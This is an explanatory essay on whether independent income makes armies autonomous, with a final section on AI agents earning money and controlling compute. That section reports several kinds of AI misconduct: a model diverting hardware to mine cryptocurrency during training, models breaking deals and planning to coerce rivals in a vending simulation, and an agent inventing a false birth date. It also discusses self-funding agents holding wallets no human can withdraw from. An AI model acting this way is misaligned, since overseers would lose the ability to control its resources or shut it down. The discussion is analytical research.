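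The state owns Agrinas, so it is not a military business in the sense that the old foundations' companies were, and its profits do not automatically belong to officers. Army units could still benefit if Agrinas paid them for building work and they kept the fees, but outsiders cannot check whether this happens without published budgets.

The draft regulation would affect the army's income more directly. Article 143 of the leaked text lists three sources of money for the TNI: the state budget, regional budgets and other "legitimate and non-binding" sources. The Jakarta Post's *Draft TNI regulation on funding raises concerns over military neutrality* (2026) warns that outside funders could gain influence over the TNI. The word "non-binding" is presumably meant to prevent that by ruling out gifts with conditions attached.

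Even a gift without conditions would be money that parliament could not threaten to withhold. Payments from regional budgets raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The draft would give a legal basis to such payments, which local governments used to hide, but it is hard to reconcile with a 2002 defence law that requires all military funding to come from the central budget.

In June 2026 civil society groups complained that the government was still working on the regulation behind closed doors, according to Tribunnews' *RPP Tugas TNI Dikritik, Masyarakat Sipil Sebut Berpotensi Hidupkan Dwifungsi Militer*. It is unclear whether the regulation still contains the funding clause.

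### Is the army still short of money?

Indonesia's defence budget for 2026 is Rp187.1 trillion (about $10.5 billion), or roughly 0.8 per cent of GDP. Many countries in the region spend closer to 1.5 per cent. The Jakarta Post's *Military budget swells as roles expand to civilians* (2026) puts the budget at Rp125.9 trillion in 2021 and Rp190.5 trillion in 2024, but estimates that actual spending reached Rp247.5 trillion in 2025. The 2026 budget is almost a quarter below that estimate, but this doesn't show that spending will fall, because actual spending in 2026 could also end up well above the budget.

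The defence ministry and the TNI will receive Rp189 trillion in 2027, Rp50 trillion more than the government's first indicative ceiling, according to CNN Indonesia's *Kemhan dan TNI Dapat Anggaran Rp189 Triliun di APBN 2027* (2026). The total is only about 1 per cent higher than in the 2026 budget.

The government has at least begun to deal with low pay. In 2026 it raised soldiers' performance allowance from 70 to 90 per cent, the first increase since 2018, according to CNN Indonesia's *Alasan Pemerintah Naikkan Tukin Pegawai Kemhan-TNi hingga 90 Persen* (2026). It has also recruited around 24,000 soldiers for mainly non-combat work in new "territorial development battalions". A government can reasonably want soldiers to farm and build bridges, but that choice weakens its argument that the military needs outside funding because defence is short of money.

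### Self-financing or presidential control?

These changes can be read as the military's return to business. Siahaan (2025), in *The grip of military capitalism on state-owned enterprises in Indonesia*, points to military figures who head state companies, including a former air force officer at the airline Garuda and an active general at Bulog, the state logistics agency. In January 2025 the defence ministry also gave about 200 colonels a crash course in business management to prepare them to run state and regional companies. Siahaan traces the pattern to decades of underfunding, during which officers learned to use business to survive and to gain political power.

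An analysis in Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne publication, concludes instead that Prabowo wants a strong army that is loyal to him personally, not an independent one that could threaten his power. According to the analysis, he distrusts the civilian bureaucracy and prefers an organisation that is used to taking orders. His government has set up 155 development battalions, with companies of soldiers for farming, livestock, health care and construction, and plans another 150 in 2026.

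The second reading better fits what is known about where the money comes from. The battalions use the defence budget, the cooperatives use village funds, and the state owns the companies that officers run. Under Suharto, commanders raised money themselves and spent much of it as they liked, and there is little evidence so far that the new programmes have brought that back. Siahaan's examples show officers gaining jobs and influence, which matter for civilian control but are not an income. His strongest evidence is Article 143, because a president who wanted the army to depend on him would have little reason to let it collect money elsewhere.

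The first reading would become much more convincing if army units began to keep fees from Agrinas or donations from companies in their own accounts. That change could also come later, under a president whom the officers trust less. President Sukarno put officers in charge of the nationalised Dutch companies. Suharto had replaced him within about a decade, and officers continued to dominate large state enterprises, including the oil company Pertamina, into the 1970s.

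## Does independent income make armies autonomous, or do powerful armies obtain the income?

Pakistan's army had governed the country before it founded most of its businesses, and Indonesian officers took over Dutch companies before Sukarno formally put them in charge. Such histories make it hard to tell whether the income made officers independent or whether they obtained it because they were already independent. Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing large numbers of countries. A few individual countries also provide evidence, because their armies had a lot of their own income but little independence, or the reverse.

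There are three competing accounts of why armies with independent income are often powerful. In the income account, officers become harder to control once they have money of their own. In the power account, armies that already dominate politics use their position to get the money. In the loyalty account, rulers give officers businesses so that the officers won't remove them from office.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
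|---|---|---|
| Income | Autonomy grows after the income arrives and shrinks when it goes | Armies with large businesses that obey, or armies without them that do not |
| Power | Officers gain political power first and lose their businesses when they lose it | Politically weak armies with large businesses |
| Loyalty | Rulers grant businesses when they fear or need the army, and coups become rarer | Businesses that leave the risk of a coup unchanged |

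All three accounts could be true of the same army at different times. A president who fears a coup might give his generals a cement company, and twenty years later their successors might use its profits to ignore a budget cut. A researcher would favour the loyalty account after studying only the gift, or the income account after studying only the budget cut.

### When armies go into business

In *State Security or Exploitation*, Izadi (2022) used original data on many countries to examine how military businesses begin. Militaries are more likely to enter the economy when their institutional interests are at risk and when the government has to rely on them to keep power. Izadi concludes that leaders let the military profit in order to stay in office.

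This fits poorly with a simple version of the power account, because an army that could take whatever it wanted would not need to wait until its interests were at risk. But a government that cannot survive without its soldiers has already given them a good deal of power, so the power and loyalty accounts overlap. Izadi's finding does not test the income account, because data on how military businesses begin cannot show what officers do once they have those businesses.

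Egypt under Hosni Mubarak fits Izadi's theory well. Diwan (2020), in *Armed Forces in Power and in Business*, reports that Egyptian public spending fell from 62 per cent of GDP in 1981 to 33 per cent by the time Mubarak lost power. Military spending fell from 8 per cent of GDP in 1984 to around 2 per cent in 2015. Mubarak had less to give his officers, so he let them earn money in markets where they had advantages over private companies. The LSE student project *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* treats a government's shrinking capacity to pay its military as a warning sign, based on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. If that is right, letting the military run businesses is one way for a poor government to keep paying it.

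Some military businesses began without a ruler's permission. Some Indonesian units smuggled goods during the war of independence because the new state had little money for them, not because anyone was trying to buy their loyalty.

### Do military enterprises prevent coups?

If rulers give companies to officers to prevent coups, coups should become rarer afterwards. Prina tested this with data on 173 countries. His main model covers 5,323 country-years (one country in one year) between 1960 and 2010, and 232 of them had a coup attempt. He looked for "institutional" enterprises, where the armed forces ran both commercial and arms companies within their own hierarchy, and found them in about one country-year in seven.

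The model estimates the chance of a coup attempt, controlling for national income, spending per soldier, political unrest, the time since the last coup and several other factors. It puts the chance at 5.8 per cent a year in autocracies without these enterprises and 1.4 per cent in autocracies with them. Prina found no effect in democracies, which he thinks may be because they can't easily transfer large assets to officers and tend to treat soldiers better. The effect also faded in countries with incomes above about $7,000 per head.

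The difference between 5.8 and 1.4 per cent depends on very few events. Of the 106 coup attempts in autocracies, only five happened where the army had these enterprises, so another five over half a century would have doubled the raw rate there. Richer autocracies are even harder to judge, because only 18 country-years in the data combine an autocracy, institutional enterprises and an income above $7,000 per head.

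Rulers who gave officers companies also tended to spend more on their armies through the ordinary budget. Among autocracies below $7,000 per head, those with institutional enterprises spent an average of $7,948 per soldier, compared with $4,347 in the others. The model controls for spending per soldier, but not for promotions, cabinet posts and other favours that the same rulers may have handed out.

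A more serious problem is that rulers choose which armies get companies. Statisticians often deal with this by finding something that affects which armies get them but has no other connection with coups. Prina knew of nothing suitable, so he relied on the order of events, relating each year's coup attempts to whether the army had companies the year before. He also sorted country-years by their estimated coup risk in the previous year.

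| Estimated risk in the previous year | Coup attempts without enterprises | Coup attempts with enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 58 in 1,955 country-years (3.0%) | 12 in 569 country-years (2.1%) |
| Higher | 167 in 2,769 country-years (6.0%) | 12 in 224 country-years (5.4%) |

Among countries with similar risk, the enterprises made a difference of less than one percentage point. The table covers every type of regime, so it dilutes an effect that Prina found mainly in autocracies. But it also weakens his argument that the true effect must be larger than his estimate. That would be true if rulers gave companies mainly to armies that would otherwise have attempted more coups than average, but 72 per cent of the country-years with enterprises were in the lower-risk group. If the companies went mostly to armies that were unlikely to rebel anyway, the estimate exaggerates their effect. The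 table can't establish this, because companies that had existed for years may themselves have lowered the risk.

Rulers most need loyal officers during mass protests. Soliman's *‘Defection-Proofed’ Militaries and Authoritarian Regime Survival* compares the financial rewards that militaries controlled in Indonesia in 1998, Thailand in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Egypt in 2011. Iranian security forces put down the 2009 protests, while Indonesian and Egyptian commanders let their presidents fall and Thai commanders removed the prime minister themselves. Armed forces in all four countries had business interests, so these did not reliably secure loyalty to a particular ruler, since officers who expect to keep their companies under the next ruler have little reason to defend the current one.

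### Why fewer coups do not mean more civilian control

Officers attempt a coup to replace the ruler, whereas civilian control concerns who makes military policy while the ruler stays in place. An army that already gets what it wants can pose little risk of a coup and still not be under civilian control.

*When do militaries undermine democratization?*, political scientist Sharan Grewal's summary of his research for Brookings, describes two main strategies dictators use to keep their armies from rebelling. They can give the army money and political power so that it does not want to rebel, or they can keep it too weak to try. Using military budgets as a rough measure, Grewal finds that dictators who used either strategy between 1946 and 2010 cut their yearly risk of falling to a coup from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. One therefore could not tell from the coup record alone which strategy a dictator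 had used.

Grewal also examined 80 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1950 and 2010. If the dictator had spent more than 30 per cent of the state budget on the military, the new democracy had a 40 per cent chance of falling to a coup within ten years. For democracies that inherited the weakest armies, the chance was below 10 per cent. These figures use official budgets, so they show that an army can become dangerous to democracy on money the government provides.

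Weak armies have a different drawback, which is that elected leaders who inherit a marginalised army are about three times more likely to overturn democracy from within. When Tunisia's army helped President Kais Saied close parliament in 2021, it was under civilian control only in the narrow sense that its officers were obeying a civilian.

Markarian Senagani (2017), in *Governing Militaries in Liberalizing Economies*, makes a similar criticism of research that looks only at coups. An autocracy may never have a coup and still have officers who shape its foreign or economic policy. Data on coup attempts also miss some threats. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 281 were conspiracies that never became attempts. If a president hears of a plot and prevents an attempt by giving the plotters what they want, a count of attempts omits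 it.

Egypt shows that a long period without a coup can be misleading. When Prina's statistics end in 2010, Egypt's army had large businesses and had not overthrown a ruler for decades. Three years later it removed an elected president. This does not contradict Prina's results, since he found no protective effect in democracies, and he asks whether such armies are "coup-proofed but waiting in the wings". But the companies that may have protected Mubarak from a coup did not protect Mohamed Morsi. Diwan reports that Morsi had reduced the military's share of public spending from 6 to 4.3 per cent. If outside income had made Egyptian officers indifferent to the budget, they would have had less reason to resent this reduction.

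### Resources that arrive through the government

Foreign help is another way to examine the loyalty account, because it can give an army valuable resources even if the army has no income of its own. Governments now often arrange such help through defence cooperation agreements. Kinne (2019), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset (DCAD)*, describes these as bilateral treaties for routine cooperation in training, joint exercises, arms trade and weapons production. Governments have signed nearly 2,000 of them since 1980.

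*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) examines how such cooperation affects relations between governments and their militaries. The answer also bears on military businesses. Because a government signs a defense agreement and can let it lapse, officers who want the training and weapons it provides have a reason to keep the government's support. Profits from a military company give them no such reason. If both kinds of resources were associated with fewer coups, the explanation would be the benefits officers receive rather than the independence of the income.

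Governments don't sign agreements at random, however. McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, find that measures to prevent coups can make a non-democratic government less likely to form alliances. A country may therefore have few foreign partners because of how its ruler manages the army. The type of agreement may also matter. Tamamizu (2026), in *Shielding the State, Shaking the Regime*, finds that nonaggression and neutrality pacts have no systematic effect on domestic security. Such pacts are promises to stay out of a fight, so there is no obvious reason they would make officers better off.

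### Algeria and Sudan: autonomy on the government's money

Algeria's army was powerful long before 2019, and the government paid for it generously. Diwan reports that defence spending doubled between 2008 and 2015 to more than $10 billion. The military's share of government spending rose from 8 per cent in 2008 to over 15 per cent in 2017, even though oil revenues halved in roughly the same period. President Abdelaziz Bouteflika's circle dominated business and largely kept the army out of it, although *Entrepreneurial Officers* (2019), a thesis at Boğaziçi University, includes Algeria in its comparison of armed forces that have commercial enterprises.

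Algeria's army depended on the budget, yet its chief, Ahmed Gaid Salah, forced President Bouteflika out during the mass protests of 2019. If independent income is what makes armies autonomous, this army should have been easier to control. The government controlled the army's budget but had raised it for a decade, perhaps because it was afraid not to. Diwan argues that a strong army has a motive to intervene during a transition because an elected government can't credibly promise to keep overpaying it. An army that lives off the budget has more to lose from such a government than one with its own companies, so budget dependence can make officers more willing to intervene.

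Events in Algeria after Gaid Salah took control support the view that powerful armies obtain independent income. He targeted the businessmen closest to Bouteflika, as the new military rulers of Egypt and Sudan did with the partners of the governments they had replaced. Diwan sees this as a way to stop opponents from raising money in the private sector, and as a reason armies expand their business activities after seizing power.

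Sudan had one force funded from the budget and another that earned its own money. After South Sudan became independent in 2011, Sudan's oil revenues collapsed and the government halved its spending as a share of GDP. It protected the army, whose share of government spending rose from 21 per cent in 2007 to about 31 per cent in 2017. President Omar al-Bashir pushed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group he had used in Darfur, to finance itself, partly by smuggling gold and weapons.

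In April 2019 both forces turned against Bashir, so neither source of money had bought him lasting loyalty. In April 2023 they went to war with each other. Gold helps explain how the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces could afford to fight the national army, and this is some of the best evidence for the income account. But the paramilitaries also had foreign support and tens of thousands of experienced fighters, many of whom had been fighting in Darfur before the gold trade made their commanders rich.

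### China: an army that gave its companies back

The Chinese Communist Party formally allowed the People's Liberation Army to go into business in 1985, while Deng Xiaoping was holding down defence spending. The army soon had thousands of companies. In December 1998 the party announced that the army had given up its commercial operations.

The order took a long time to carry out. *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations* (Mulvenon 2001) describes repeated clean-up campaigns by the central leadership and "foot-dragging on the part of local military officials". The army also kept some commercial work under the name of "paid services", which, according to a Hoover Institution article, included treating civilian patients in military hospitals, leasing warehouses to companies and hiring out song and dance troupes. In November 2015 the party and the army announced a three-year plan to end these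 services too, and in July 2019 the military leadership declared the plan complete.

More than twenty years passed between the first announcement and the last. Local officers evidently valued the income and could delay its loss, as the income account would predict. But although they hid warehouses and kept their hospital fees, they did not challenge the party over who governed China or what the army was for. The party had other means of control, including political officers inside military units and the final say on promotions. It could also afford to raise the defence budget as it took the companies away, because the economy was growing fast.

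China is therefore evidence that a large independent income does not by itself free an army from political control. The case is less informative about elected governments because the party, unlike Chile's reformers, has never had to win the votes of the army's allies, and it can dismiss a general without a public debate.

### Egypt, Iran and Turkey

Markarian Senagani compares China with Egypt and Iran. All three governments had used their militaries for economic development, and all three opened up their economies from the 1980s onwards. Their militaries then expanded into finance, banking and trade. The military ended up with near-total autonomy in Egypt, much less in Iran and none in China. The Iranian case concerns the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which is separate from the regular army. It became an established political and economic player but did not take over the government.

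Markarian Senagani attributes the difference to competition. China introduced markets gradually and its private companies became strong, so officers found it hard to run businesses while defending the country. Egypt privatised quickly without creating much competition, and officers could use their connections to win business and then press the government for more. *The Military and Private Business Actors in the Global South* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) also treats the private sector's autonomy as one of several factors that shape relations between armies and business.

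The theory can explain why similar reforms led to such different results. But the foot-dragging that Mulvenon describes suggests that many Chinese officers still found business worthwhile and left because the party told them to. Causation may also run the other way. While Egypt was opening its economy, a 1986 customs law exempted the military's imports and a 2005 income tax law exempted its business profits. Prina says these exemptions helped military companies undercut private competitors. Diwan notes that private investment in Egypt fell to 6 per cent of GDP as the army's economic role grew. A ruling party strong enough to refuse its generals such privileges might produce both a competitive economy and an obedient army.

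Iran's Revolutionary Guard answered to the Supreme Leader, who is not directly elected, rather than to the president, who is. Its business empire could make it independent of elected politicians while it remained loyal to the Supreme Leader. Indonesia's army may be moving towards a similar position under a president who wants it as his own instrument. A single score for "military autonomy" would not show whom an army is independent of.

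Turkey is the best evidence that an army's money and political power do not always rise and fall together. Abul-Magd, Akça and Marshall (2020), in *Two Paths to Dominance*, find that military businesses in both Turkey and Egypt used institutional privileges to dominate the economy. Both armies had also governed or strongly influenced their countries for decades. By 2020 Egypt's military fully controlled the state, while Turkey's had little political influence. A coup attempt by part of the Turkish armed forces in July 2016 failed within a day, and the government dismissed thousands of officers.

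It is hard to explain why Turkish officers could not use their wealth to stop this decline if independent income makes armies autonomous, or why the businesses survived it if an army's income depends on its power. The legal form of OYAK, the officers' pension fund, may explain both. It protected the money from the government, but it also prevented commanders from simply spending officers' savings on a political fight.

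### How much difference does the money make?

Algeria shows that an army can be autonomous without independent income, and Turkey and China show that such income is not enough to make an army autonomous. The income can still reinforce autonomy that officers have for other reasons, for example by helping them wait out a budget cut. It also gives them something to defend. Ecuadorian officers who joined the 2000 coup listed the loss of an oil levy among their reasons.

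Nobody has a good estimate of how strong this reinforcing effect is. Ideally, researchers would compare a politically dominant army that loses its income with a similar one that keeps it. But governments take the income away only when they are already strong enough to do so, as in China in 1998 and Ecuador in 2008. If the army is obedient afterwards, the loss of income may have had little to do with it.

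Findings about long-lived enterprises are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Prina found that in autocracies the risk of a coup was lower the longer the army had owned its enterprises. But an army can own companies for thirty years only if nobody takes them away, and it is more likely to keep them in a stable country, so stability could explain both the long ownership and the lower risk. Secrecy also distorts the data, because researchers can count only the enterprises they find, and an army that hides its companies well enough is recorded as having none.

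Reading only the best-known cases also makes money and power look more closely linked than they are. Pakistan, Egypt and Indonesia attract researchers because their armies are both rich and powerful. Researchers rarely write books about an army with a few farms and no political ambitions.

A fairer test would use a change in income that domestic politics did not cause. Chile had one in the mid-2000s, when world copper prices, which neither the generals nor the politicians controlled, rose and brought the military a windfall. The extra money did not protect the military's political privileges. This is only a partial test, because Chilean officers could spend the copper money only on weapons. The profits of Pakistan's Fauji Foundation and Egypt's military companies were not restricted in this way, but neither country has had a comparable windfall for researchers to study.

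## Can AI systems already earn money and pay for what they run on?

AI systems already sell goods and complete paid freelance work, but mostly with money, accounts and computers that people supply. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three leading models started fifteen online businesses on 30 November 2026 with $1,000 each. After 77 hours all fifteen had lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. An AI system needs less than an army does, mainly computing power and software services, but public tests of real businesses run by AI agents have not yet shown that the businesses can pay for these needs.

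### Who controls the money?

Most of the money that AI systems earn belongs to a person or company. When a customer pays for a chatbot subscription, the money goes to the developer's bank account and the model has no access to it. Individuals can also earn money through AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a man whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

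An owner can also give an agent custody of money, for example through a company card with a spending limit. The agent chooses what to buy, but the owner can cancel the card or empty the account at any time.

An AI system would have something like an army's protected profits only if it controlled earnings that no human could withdraw. Cryptocurrency makes this technically possible, because anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend the money in it without a bank checking their identity. If only the system could use the key, the person who launched it could not take the money back. The law does not recognise software as an owner, but a person's legal claim to the money would be of little use if they couldn't move it.

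Qu and colleagues describe three ways of dividing earnings between agents and their developer. An agent can keep everything in its own wallet, use a shared wallet that the developer can withdraw from, or keep a private wallet and pay part of any surplus into a shared one, as a kind of tax. The researchers expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues treat it as only partly independent. They note that most such agents rely on issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, and that a platform can cut off this income by changing its rules. A person may also have a copy of the key to an agent's wallet, and so be able to spend from it.

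### The "self-sovereign agent" and its break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, obtains enough money or computing credit without a fixed sponsor, is hard for any single actor to shut down, and changes its methods when conditions change. They divide the path to such a system into four levels.

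| Level | What the agent can do | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with software tools | A sponsor who supplies accounts, computing power and payment |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend money, and cover its costs | A particular host or account, which someone can close |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Continue after losing one host | Methods of earning that may stop working |
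| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Adapt its methods as well | No single sponsor or administrator |

A self-funding AI system, which pays its running costs from earnings it controls, is at level 2. Its host could still switch it off, however much money the system had.

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

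Inference is the cost of running the model. Tools are outside services the agent pays for, cloud covers servers and storage, and transactions are payment fees. Retries are the money wasted on failed attempts.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but say there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They argue that an agent would only need to make a profit in one narrow field. The formula leaves out who controls the money, so a profitable product whose owner collects the surplus would also meet the condition.

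### Freelance work and the cost of failure

The Remote Labor Index provides realistic figures on what AI systems could earn. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 completed, paid freelance projects, including 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the median price was $200.

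When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

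Some of the improvement came from higher spending. The original tests allowed an agent to spend up to $30 per project, while the limit for Fable 5 was $150. A self-funding agent would have to pay the extra cost itself.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 projects and clients accept 16 of them, close to Fable 5's rate. Each attempt costs $70: $60 for the model, $5 for tools and $5 for servers. Clients pay nothing for work they reject, and the freelance platform and payment company together take 10 per cent of what clients do pay. The table also shows results for cheaper projects and for an agent that spends $150 per attempt on the model.

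| 100 attempts, 16 accepted | $600 projects, $70 per attempt | $200 projects, $70 per attempt | $600 projects, $160 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9,600 | $3,200 | $9,600 |
| Cost of accepted work | $1,120 | $1,120 | $2,560 |
| Cost of rejected work | $5,880 | $5,880 | $13,440 |
| Fees | $960 | $320 | $960 |
| Profit or loss | $1,640 profit | $4,120 loss | $7,360 loss |
| Success rate needed to break even | 13% | 39% | 30% |

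Even the profitable agent spends more than five times as much on rejected work as on accepted work, and it needs savings to cover a run of rejections. With $1,000 it could pay for 14 attempts, and there is about a 9 per cent chance that clients would reject them all. The agent would then run out of money before its first payment, even though its expected profit was positive.

The example assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, which gives this assumption some support. But agents in the index receive their projects, so the results leave out the cost of finding clients, and few clients would keep hiring a freelancer who failed five times out of six.

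An agent could improve its results by taking only the work it does well. Scale Labs found that early successes clustered in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. To do this reliably, the agent would have to recognise its own bad work, which the index's organisers found hard to automate. Their AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human reviewers did. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

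### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of whom worked for Anthropic. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

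The shop lost money in this first phase. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but the agent only noted the request. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who argued with it. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the two companies used newer models and gave the agent a web browser, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. The business added machines in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a simple procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, added as chief executive, was less useful. It approved about eight requests for lenient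 treatment of customers for every one it refused.

The improvement was real, but Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of tricking the agent into giving discounts. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as testers, they found new ways to get free goods. Anthropic also does not say how much the models or the people who stocked the machines cost, so the agent's profits do not show that it could have met the break-even condition.

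Claudius had less control over money than most small-shop managers. Anthropic let it collect payments but not make them, so a person had to approve every purchase. The sums were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports total sales of just over $14,000 from seven vending machines.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and trades for a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions also set a price of $100 per million tokens, or short pieces of text, that the agent generates. A run of 60 to 100 million tokens would cost $6,000 to $10,000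 at that rate, so lengthy reasoning is a serious expense for the agent.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, far more than the top models earn. But Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better than the AI running the office vending machine (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Both statements could be true if the office machine offers less room for clever trading than the simulation.

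Some models tried to earn more by pressuring their rivals. In a version with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That balance is not comparable to the $63,000 estimate, which is for an agent trading alone. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The models may have treated the simulation as a game, and Petersson says it is unclear whether they recognise that they are in an experiment.

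### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The agent had a company card and took charge of products, prices and suppliers, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It also advertised jobs and selected staff.

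By September the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes these findings from a reporter for the news site SFGATE, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and saw no customers. At that rate the remaining money would last until about the spring of 2027, although some of the early spending presumably went on opening the shop. A clerk told another publication that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist.

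The shop is a clear example of custody without ownership. Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News included "I own and operate Andon Market", but a model's statements about its own legal position are poor evidence of that position. Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, and the company is the legal employer of the staff. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that when Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

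### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November, used newer models and let them choose their own businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Andon Labs gave every business a bank account, a debit card, a payment service and web hosting. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

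| Model | Sales | Revenue | Combined loss of its five businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 |

Astra ranked first because it spent the least, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model could support itself. Fable's results are more informative. Its customers bought products including energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, and their payments covered about 41 per cent of what its businesses spent.

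Much of the shortfall came from advertisements that led to few sales. Faisal reports that 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same advertisements would have brought in about $1,640, slightly less than the $1,711 that the businesses spent. This comparison assumes that the extra orders would have cost nothing to fill, and it leaves out the cost of the model.

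The trial lasted only 77 hours, and most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so it is better evidence of how much the agents still depended on people than of whether they can make a profit. Astra asked for human help 21 times and would not agree to websites' terms on behalf of the businesses it ran. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, while Neon made one up twice. A company can give an agent a debit card, but many online services are set up for human customers.

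### Agents that had to pay for their own running

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, placed groups of six agents in a simulated world where they needed "energy" to keep running. Each agent began with 38 units, used 3 a day and another 0.08 each time it called the model, and stopped for good at zero. Every day the agents could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles.

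In the twelve main runs, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of their charges of about 3,800, and relied mainly on their starting balances. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. With no income, it would have lasted about eight days at the same rate of spending.

The three daily puzzles offered 70 units, enough to support all six agents, which together used about 29 units a day. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles across all twelve runs. More capable models might have solved enough to survive, so the result probably reflects these models and puzzles more than self-funding in general.

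### Control of computing capacity and power

An AI system can also control the resources it runs on without earning anything. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that, during training, a model from an Alibaba-affiliated team diverted hardware to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Companies have deliberately given AI systems some control over their data centres, which house the computers that run AI models and other online services.

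Google announced in 2018 that an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory was directly controlling the cooling of several data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best settings within safety limits. A separate local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out. Operators could switch off AI control at any time and return to the older automatic rules.

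AI has a less direct role in deciding which computing jobs run where. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve produced a short piece of code that engineers could read before using and remove afterwards, but did not assign the jobs itself.

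Other software adjusts how much power computers use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, a system from the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 per cent for three hours while the electricity grid was under strain. It did this by slowing down jobs that users had marked in advance as flexible.

In each of these cases the company owned the equipment and people could overrule the software. The AI systems also had narrow tasks, and nothing suggests that any of them used its position to obtain more computing power for itself. If a more general agent did the same work, the main concern would be its control over scarce chips rather than money. Even without a bank account, it could favour the jobs of some users, including other copies of the same model, over those of others.

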